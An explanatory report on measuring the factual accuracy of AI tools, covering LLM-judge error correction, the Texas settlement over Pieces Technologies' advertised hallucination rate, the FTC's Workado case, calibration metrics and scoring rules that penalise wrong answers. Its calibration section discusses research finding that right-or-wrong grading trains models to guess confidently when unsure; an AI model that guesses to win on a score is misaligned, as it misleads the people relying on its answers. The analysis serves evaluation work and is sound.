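In practice errors are not independent, so neither rate can replace the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For the older model o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong and 22.0% of answers had at least one major error. For GPT-5 with reasoning, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. GPT-5's answers averaged seven or eight claims, so independent errors at a rate of 4.5% would have put at least one error in nearly 30% of them. Most of its errors must therefore have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

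OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on one test set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. That is a large improvement, but a buyer can't work out an accuracy level to declare from a relative figure, because the error rate could have fallen from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also measures whether the model repeats specific errors that users reported in earlier models' answers. The software company could do the same with errors that caseworkers report.

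### Model judges make mistakes too

Nearly all of these scores come from model judges, because human checking is slow. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to check just over 120 claims for *HalluHard*. Their consensus agreed with the automated judge on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. With so few claims, the judge's lead over SAFE amounts to about seven decisions.

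A single agreement rate hides which kind of mistake a judge makes. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims or answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported ones that it rejects. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges for FACTS Grounding on 320 answers that people had labelled. Their published rates imply these counts for three of them:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall agreement |
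|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 183/252 = 73% | 46/68 = 68% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210/252 = 83% | 33/68 = 49% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, older prompt | 249/252 = 99% | 10/68 = 15% | 80.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often but accepted 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose the other two models, using a metric that weights the grounded and ungrounded classes equally.

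Changing the judges can greatly affect scores. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently under the judges from the benchmark's first version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.2% on the second version, which uses the same prompts with new judges. The preview may have differed a little from the final model, but the change of judges probably explains most of the gap.

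A checker can also get the average right while getting individual claims wrong. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT checked individual claims more accurately, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so it overestimated the overall score. A smaller model combined with a statistical check made mistakes in both directions, which largely cancelled out. It estimated ChatGPT's score at 58.7%, compared with the human figure of 58.3%. But its estimate for PerplexityAI was about 10 points too low, so a checker that works for one system may not work for another.

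### Correcting the score

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect on the average. Let p be the true share of supported claims. The judge accepts most of the supported claims and some of the unsupported ones, so the share it passes is

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

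*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. The formula requires the judge to be better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 90% of the benefits tool's claims. Then the true share of supported claims is p = (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.75, or about 93%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 933 are supported and 67 are not. The judge wrongly rejects about 47 of the supported claims and wrongly accepts about 13 of the unsupported ones, so the raw score is too low. With this judge, the raw score is too low when the true share is above 80% and too high when it is below.

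The correction is much larger for weaker judges. If the GPT-5 judge in the table passed 70% of answers, the true share would be about 93%, compared with about 58% if Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the same share.

The provider has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-checked claims, which should come from the same task as the test. Lee and colleagues' method allows the human-checked sample to contain a different proportion of errors from the test, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. That assumption may fail across tasks, because a judge that detects a wrong date in a biography may miss one in a badly scanned payslip.

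*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using one human-checked sample for several models needs justification. A better model may make subtler errors that the judge is worse at catching. If the software company switches models and specificity drops from 0.80 to 0.60, the dashboard could still show a raw score of 90% while the true share falls from 93% to 91%.

Estimating the judge's error rates also adds uncertainty. Suppose people checked 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims to get the rates of 0.95 and 0.80. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% confidence interval around the 93% estimate runs from about 88% to 100%, even with 1,000 claims in the test. If the same people had checked 200 randomly chosen claims and ignored the judge, the interval would have been about 89% to 96%. Both intervals treat claims as independent, so they are probably too narrow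 when ten claims come from one answer.

So in this example the judge makes the headline figure less precise. According to Lee and colleagues, a corrected judge beats human checking alone when the judge is very reliable and the true share is closer to 50%. They examined seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. A provider whose tool is right more than 90% of the time should probably get its declared accuracy from human checks and use the judge for other purposes.

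### Nine correct claims and a wrong date

A caseworker asks the tool about a claimant's last job. The answer contains ten claims, and nine of them are right, including her employer, occupation and hours. The tenth gives the end date as 31 May instead of 31 March. The answer's claim-level score is 90%, but the authority starts her benefit two months late because of the wrong date.

FActScore explicitly gives every claim equal weight. An alternative is to weight each claim by the harm an error in it could do, then divide the weight of the supported claims by the total weight. If the date counts ten times as much as each of the other claims, the answer scores 9/19, or 47%. But the tool can still raise its score by adding trivial facts. With nine more, all correct, it would score 18/28, or 64%, even though the claimant's benefit would still start two months late.

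Under FACTS Grounding's rule, one bad claim fails the whole answer, so good claims can't dilute it. The rule is too blunt for the benefits tool, since a misspelt employer name would count as much as a wrong date. The provider could apply it only to claims that can change a decision, such as dates, amounts, household members and reasons for leaving a job. Experienced caseworkers would have to mark these for each question before the test, because a detail such as an address rarely matters for unemployment benefit but can be decisive for help with the rent.

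Suppose the tool's 1,000 test answers contain 10,000 claims, and 2,000 of these can change a decision. If 200 claims are wrong, including 80 of the 2,000, the tool gets 98% of all claims right and 96% of those that can change a decision. If the 80 errors are in 80 different answers, 8% of answers could lead to a wrong decision. The provider could truthfully declare 98%, but the 8% is far more useful to the authority. None of these figures includes omissions, which the provider would have to count separately against a list of essential facts.

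The judge is useful here as a filter. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, it would reject 64 of the 80 wrong critical claims and 96 correct ones. People could then find most of the serious errors by checking 160 claims instead of 2,000. They would still have to sample the 1,840 claims the judge passed, because about 16 of those would be wrong.

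## Texas and Pieces Technologies: a hallucination rate tested by a regulator

A provider could leave out trivial errors and advertise only how rarely its tool makes serious ones. Pieces Technologies, a company in the Dallas area, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 for its software, which summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. In 2024 the Texas attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, alleged that the figure was probably wrong.

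### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients within seven months. The announcement gave a hallucination rate of "<.001" at the top and a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1% further down, both of which mean less than 1 in 1,000. Later that year the company put the severe rate at "under 0.001%", or less than 1 in 100,000, according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems*. The claims are consistent, since a rate below 1 in 100,000 is also below 1 in 1,000, but a hospital manager could easily have taken ".001" and "0.001%" for the same figure.

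The company also guaranteed very low rates in its contracts and audited them through its own programme, according to Pieces Technologies' *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock*. The guarantee is some evidence that the company believed its figure, but it costs the company money only when someone notices a severe error.

### What the state alleged and what Pieces agreed to

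The Texas Attorney General set out the state's case in a press release on 18 September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. The investigation found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. The press release doesn't give a corrected rate or describe any test of the summaries.

Texas relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* points out that the state did so even though Pieces marketed to hospitals rather than consumers. The settlement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise that the parties filed in court in late August 2024, according to Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*. Pieces paid no penalty.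 Under the statute, in FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, such an assurance is not an admission, but a later breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, which means it is enough to prove one unless the company rebuts it.

Under the settlement's central term, whenever Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark for its generative AI, it must disclose what the metric means and how the company calculates it, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. This option seems to protect hospitals less, because an auditor could confirm a "severe" hallucination rate of "fewer than 1 in 100,000" without the advertisement explaining what "severe" means.

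Pieces must also give its customers documentation of known risks, limitations and potential misuses. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes a clause requiring whatever users reasonably need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy". That clause could be the most useful term, since a hospital that counts errors itself doesn't have to rely on the error rate the seller reports.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said the attorney general had misrepresented the agreement. According to Pieces, the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products. This is partly fair, because the terms are mostly about disclosure, but they also require Pieces to warn customers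 about physical injury from inaccurate outputs, which is hard to separate from safety. No court decided whether the advertised rate was true.

The duties last five years, into 2029, although Pieces said the attorney general could lift them on request after one year. As of December 2026, no early release or breach appears to have been made public. The business seems to have survived the case. MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Ohio, chose the company's platform in 2025, by which time the software had written more than 6.7 million summaries. Smarter Technologies bought the company in September 2025.

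### Why the claim needs about 300,000 checks

Suppose severe errors occur in a share p of all summaries, and doctors check n summaries chosen at random. If the errors are independent, the chance that the doctors find none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To support the claim that the rate is below p with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a clean result would have a chance of at most 5% if the rate were really p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

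n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, n is about 300,000, and every one of those summaries has to be free of severe errors. If the doctors find one severe error, they need about 474,000 summaries, and if they find two, about 630,000.

The company's earlier claim, from August 2023, was a rate of less than 1 in 1,000. Proving that would take only about 3,000 clean summaries, which a well-organised team of doctors could realistically check.

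Pieces produced a million summaries in seven months, so it had the 300,000 needed for the stronger claim in about two. Checking them is the harder part. In a study reported by Clinical Trials Arena, a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label the hallucinations in one AI summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or more than 250 years of full-time work. Doctors who looked only for severe errors would be faster, but even at five minutes per summary they would need 25,000 hours.

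Published evaluations are far smaller than this. A hospital study from May 2026, summarised in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), collected detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. If none had contained a severe error, the rule of three would have supported a rate below 3%. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators judged 1,469 answers that a system gave to clinicians in African primary care. Only one answer was irrelevant to the clinical problem, but the 95% interval for the rate of such failures extends to 0.4%, 400 times the rate Pieces advertised.

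The rule of three also assumes that errors in different summaries are independent. A million summaries for 72,000 patients is about 14 per patient, and a false allergy in Monday's summary may well reappear in Tuesday's. In the worst case, where all of a patient's summaries are right or wrong together, a perfect record for 72,000 patients would support only a rate below 1 in 24,000. The correct limit is probably somewhere between that and the one that assumes independence. Pieces was also revising its software and tailoring it to individual hospitals, so 300,000 clean summaries might have come from several versions, and the next version could be worse.

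Refuting such a claim takes far less work than proving it. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a regulator who had 3,000 summaries checked would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, that chance would be only 3%, so even one severe error would be strong evidence against the claim. But a sample of this size is likely to refute the claim only if the true rate is far higher than advertised. A true rate of 3 in 100,000 would also make the advertisement false, but the 3,000 summaries would very likely contain no severe errors.

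### Who decides what is severe

All of these calculations assume an agreed definition of a severe hallucination. Pieces used a classification it had developed over several years, and said the industry had no common one for hospital summaries. That was a reasonable point in 2024, and progress since has been modest. Bednarczyk (2026) and 13 co-authors still describe structured methods for assessing the safety risks of such summaries as limited. They adapted a method that rates each type of failure by how often it occurs, how much harm it does and how easy it is to detect. Other sellers have their own scales, such as the one in Abridge's *Toward Hallucination-Free AI-Generated Clinical Notes*.

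The choice of severity scale can greatly change the rate. TORTUS, which sells a note-writing tool to doctors, reports a test of GPT-4 from early 2024 in which clinicians found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences and classed 84 of them (44%) as major. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports that 10 of 19 hallucinations in a Japanese hospital's test of AI-assisted discharge summaries were major, meaning they affected diagnosis or management. The share for the same summaries might be close to zero if "severe" covered only errors likely to kill or permanently injure a patient.

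Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Suppose a patient's record lists insulin but no diagnosis, and the summary describes the patient as diabetic. A strict grader would mark this as unsupported, but many doctors would call it an obvious inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 15% to 35% for AI clinical notes and argues that studies reporting such rates typically ignore the inferences involved in clinical reasoning. A recent review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, did not pool the results of its sources, partly because they defined hallucination differently.

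A hallucination rate also needs a unit. The 84 major hallucinations in the GPT-4 test are 0.65% of sentences, but if each was in a different note, they affected 19% of the 450 notes. Pieces' chief executive spoke of errors per summary, which is the stricter unit. If the company had counted errors per sentence instead, and its summaries had been as long as those notes, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have meant an error in roughly 1 in 3,500 summaries.

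Like FActScore, a hallucination rate does not count omissions. In the same GPT-4 test, the clinicians classed 286 consultation sentences missing from the notes as major omissions, more than three times the number of major hallucinations.

Finally, a severe error is counted only if someone finds it. At Pieces, a second layer of AI flagged questionable summaries and sent them to the company's physicians, according to D Magazine. If the physicians read only the flagged summaries and found 9 severe errors per million generated summaries, the observed rate would be 0.9 in 100,000. But if the AI flagged only one severe error in five, the true rate would be 4.5 in 100,000. The company could estimate how many errors it misses by planting known ones in test summaries. It would also have to say whether its rate includes errors that the physicians corrected before the hospital saw them.

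A reader can't interpret "fewer than 1 in 100,000" without knowing the definition, the unit and the method of checking. That is a strong argument for the settlement's central term, though none of this proves that the advertised rate was false.

### Workado's 98 percent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had an easier task in 2025. Workado sold a tool to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text, according to the Federal Register (2025). Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and the FTC alleged that the product "did no better than a coin toss", as quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025).

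The detector outputs a label, so a tester needs only a collection of texts whose origin is known and doesn't have to judge severity or grade by meaning. The gap between 98% and 53% is wide enough for a very small test to reveal. If a detector gets 11 of 20 texts right, the upper end of the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 74%, well below 98%.

Even here the figure depended on the test data. The FTC alleged that Workado's underlying model was trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic text, although the company advertised training on material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The detector may have done much better on academic text than on blog posts. If so, the deception was largely about which texts the 98% applied to.

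The final order, which the FTC approved 3–0 in August 2025, prohibits Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. The standard's requirements for AI companies are still developing, according to Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025). A sensible minimum for a claim about rare errors would be a sample large enough to support the claimed rate.

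### When a number is compulsory

Both cases began with a number the seller chose to publish. A company worried about such cases can stop advertising an error rate. But the provider of a high-risk system in the EU will have to declare an accuracy level and a metric under Article 15(3). It can still choose a metric that is easy to defend, and a vague one may be safer for it than an ambitious one.

The American cases also don't set a minimum level of accuracy. The Workado order would not stop the company from selling a detector that is right 53% of the time, as long as it described the product honestly. Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy as well as an honest declaration, so an EU authority could object to a system's accuracy even if the provider had declared it truthfully.

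The Texas terms would still be a useful model for the software company with the benefits tool. If the company declares a rate of serious errors, it should also tell the authority which errors it counted as serious, who checked the answers, and how many serious errors the checkers were likely to miss.

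## Calibration and scoring that rewards admitting uncertainty

Even with an accurate error rate, a caseworker can't tell which of today's answers to check against the file. A reliable confidence figure next to each answer could help. The usual test of reliability is calibration, or whether about 90% of the answers marked 90% are right. But a tool can pass this test and still not help caseworkers decide which answers to check.

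### Two systems with the same accuracy

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs a confidence figure between 0 and 1 for every answer and a judgement of whether the answer is right. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

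where N is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For both measures, lower is better and 0 is perfect.

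Suppose two versions of the benefits tool each get 720 of 1,000 test questions right. System A shows 90% confidence on 600 answers, 480 of them right, and 60% confidence on the other 400, 240 of them right. System B shows 72% confidence on every answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06 | 0 |
| Brier score | (480 × 0.1² + 120 × 0.9² + 240 × 0.4² + 160 × 0.6²) / 1,000 = 0.198 | (720 × 0.28² + 280 × 0.72²) / 1,000 = 0.2016 |

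System B has a perfect ECE, but it reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers. If caseworkers have time to check 400 of the 1,000 answers, they can check those System A marks 60% and find 160 of its 280 errors. With System B, they would have to choose at random and would find about 112. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) states that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always produces an ECE of zero. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE and the Brier score together with AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half (0.62 for System A and 0.5 for System B).

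The Brier score ranks the two systems correctly but narrowly, partly because it also penalises System A for overconfidence. Recalibration can easily correct this overconfidence, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists several methods. One of them, histogram binning, replaces each confidence figure with the share of answers at that level that were right, so System A would show 80% instead of 90%. Its ECE would fall to 0 and its Brier score to 0.192. Recalibration can't help System B, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

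ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a tool shows 95% confidence on half of its answers and 75% on the other half, and is right 85% of the time in both halves, its ECE is 0.10 with separate bins and 0 with one wide bin. An authority comparing two providers' ECEs therefore has to know how each chose its bins. The Brier score doesn't use bins, but it mixes calibration with accuracy. A tool that is right 95% of the time and always shows 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than System A's, although its confidence figures are as useless for finding errors as System B's.

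### Where a confidence figure comes from

Evaluators can estimate a language model's confidence from its token probabilities, from a percentage it states when asked, or from the wording of its answer. These three signals often disagree, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026).

A model writes an answer token by token and gives each token a probability, so the probability of an answer with T tokens is

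p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so evaluators often use the geometric mean instead. This average can hide doubt about the one token that matters. Suppose a model gives a 20-token answer about when a job ended, with a probability of 0.99 for 19 of the tokens and 0.5 for the month. The product is 0.41 but the geometric mean is 0.96, so a tool could show 96% confidence in the answer when the month has only a 50% probability. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "31 May" and "the end of May", also divide the probability between them. Semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning, is one attempt to deal with this.

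Anyone can ask a model for a percentage, even when its developer doesn't reveal the token probabilities, but the result depends on the wording of the request. The survey cites evidence that percentages stated by models trained on human feedback can be more reliable than the models' token probabilities. A model may also write "probably" or decline to answer. Caseworkers see these hedges and any stated percentage but never the token probabilities, so a provider that measures calibration on the probabilities is testing something its users don't rely on. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reasonably ask evaluators to specify which signal they tested.

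In a long answer, it isn't clear what the confidence refers to. If a ten-claim answer ends with "90% sure", this could mean that each claim is 90% likely to be right, or that the whole answer is. In the first case, if the errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are right is only 35% (0.9¹⁰). A "probably" in the fourth sentence may apply only to that sentence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard both confidence and correctness as unsolved problems for open-ended text. A provider could split answers into claims, as FActScore does, and collect a confidence figure and a verdict for each one. It could then compute ECE and the Brier score as usual, but any mistakes in splitting or grading the claims would carry over into the scores.

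### How well calibrated current models are

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that language models could express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, when it had only learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning. A plausible explanation is that pretraining penalises a model whenever its probabilities don't match how often words occur, so calibration is almost a by-product, while later training optimises for other goals. Both findings concern models that are long obsolete.

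More recent models are still overconfident on average. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions, following a plan registered in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

The average doesn't show how much the models' calibration differed between hard and easy questions. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they were right 58.6% of the time, but nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. In another task, the models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and stated the probability that the guess was within a given margin. For a margin of one year, the probability they stated averaged 34.2%, compared with 9.6% based on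 life tables. Over the whole task, models that reason before answering had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

The benefits tool's calibration on one set of questions may therefore not hold on another. If the provider tests and recalibrates the tool on simple questions about dates, it may be badly overconfident when caseworkers ask it to calculate back payments.

Newer models also differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 private multiple-choice questions, including 50 about details that only someone who saw a particular object or event could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, even though it was one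 of Google's newest models in the test.

The benchmark paper emphasises that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration differ, because its Brier score and that of the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. The human volunteer's results are stronger evidence. With a minute per question and internet access, the volunteer got only 70.5% of answers right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but had nearly the same Brier score, 0.105. The volunteer must have been much better at knowing which answers were doubtful.

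Model developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for them in public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They describe this as an illustration rather than a complete survey. Still, the software company should probably expect to measure calibration itself, which it would have to do for its own task even if developers published results.

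### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

One influential explanation for language models' confident errors is that the tests used to develop them reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with any chance of being right should guess. Developers choose and improve their models using tests graded this way, so they end up with models that guess.

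The paper also explains statistically where the errors come from. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has just been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This matters less for the benefits tool, which answers from a file, but the argument about grading applies fully. When the tool can't find the date in the file, a right-or-wrong test still gives it a better expected score for guessing than for admitting that it can't.

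Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

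which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper lists a penalty of 2, apparently by mistake, since the formula gives 3.)

These are System A's total scores if it answers all 1,000 questions, and if it answers only the 600 on which it is 90% confident:

| Threshold | Penalty | Answers everything | Answers only at 90% |
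|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 720 | 480 |
| 50% | 1 | 440 | 360 |
| 75% | 3 | −120 | 120 |
| 85% | 5.67 | −867 | −200 |

Abstaining when unsure lowers System A's score by a third if there is no penalty, but is clearly better with a penalty of 3. The last row shows the effect of overconfidence. System A answers because its 90% confidence is above the 85% threshold, but it is right on only 80% of these questions and would have scored higher by answering none of them.

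OpenAI's blog post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty is not enough, because models will keep learning to guess as long as the main scoreboards reward guessing. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

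### Whether models respond to a penalty

The later paper, published in *Nature*, also tests a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The published scores imply these approximate results on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right / wrong without the check | Right / wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% |
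| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also reports that the models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

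Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported a more pessimistic result in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They told ten models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. At a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made a negligible difference. The two studies used mostly different models, different questions and differently worded rules, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

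Wang and colleagues also tried using a filter outside the model to discard every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning from −0.61 to −0.03, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The improvement is large, but abstaining from every question would have scored 0. The software company could filter answers the same way with ordinary code, but it would first need to recalibrate the confidence figures.

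### Objections to the proposal

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the view that scoring incentives explain why language models give false answers. In their view, a model continues text plausibly and cannot internally recognise when it lacks a fact. Better scoring may change how often it writes "I don't know", but would not remove this underlying cause. They report that an external module, which checks each claim against a structured database and blocks those that fail, prevented all false answers in their experiments.

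They are probably right that external checks are more dependable, at least where a suitable database exists. But their claim that models have no usable information about their own uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the results of *ConfidenceBench*, where Claude Opus 4.6's answers were right more often the more confident it was. Kalai and colleagues also don't claim that scoring is the only cause of hallucination, since half of their paper is about errors that arise in pretraining. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it had a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. That example supports both sides to some extent, because such a system is not really a general-purpose language model.

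Another objection is commercial. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but warns about the effect on user experience. This may well be true of a consumer chatbot, whose users can switch to one that always answers, but it is much less convincing for a benefits office. A caseworker who reads "The file does not show when this job ended" loses only a few minutes opening the file or writing to the employer.

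Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. They also note that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") don't reflect the size of an error or capture partial hedges such as "I would guess". When a long answer could include nine certain claims and one doubtful one, the best response is usually to give the nine and flag the tenth, but a score for the whole answer can't reward that.

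### Benchmarks that deduct points

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to test factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and business. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question.

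Models have improved considerably since then. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 59% right, but about 5% wrong.

The size of the penalty also matters. Deducting one point per error makes answering worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50% confident, a threshold far too low for decisions about someone's rent. With a penalty of three points, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

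The same page reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all answers that were not fully right, including refusals. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. The measure is easy to misunderstand because a model that gets 98 of 100 questions right and the other two wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. It also differs from the rate Pieces Technologies used, which counted errors per summary.

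### What conformal prediction guarantees

A confidence threshold is only as good as the confidence figures. Conformal prediction chooses the threshold from checked examples instead, and it works even if the figures are badly calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted it to written answers, and *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) summarises their method. The software company could apply it as follows:

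1. Caseworkers check every claim in 99 of the tool's answers.
2. For each answer, the company records the confidence of the wrong claim in which the tool was most confident, or 0 if no claim is wrong.
3. It sorts these 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.82.
4. From then on, the tool deletes every claim with a confidence of 0.82 or less.

In at least 90 of the 99 checked answers, this rule would have deleted every wrong claim. In general, for n checked answers and an accepted failure rate α, the company takes the number in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee for a new answer is

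P(no wrong claim remains) ≥ 1 − α.

For standard conformal prediction, *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) also gives an upper limit on the probability of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With α = 0.1 and n = 99 answers, the probability would be between 90% and 91%.

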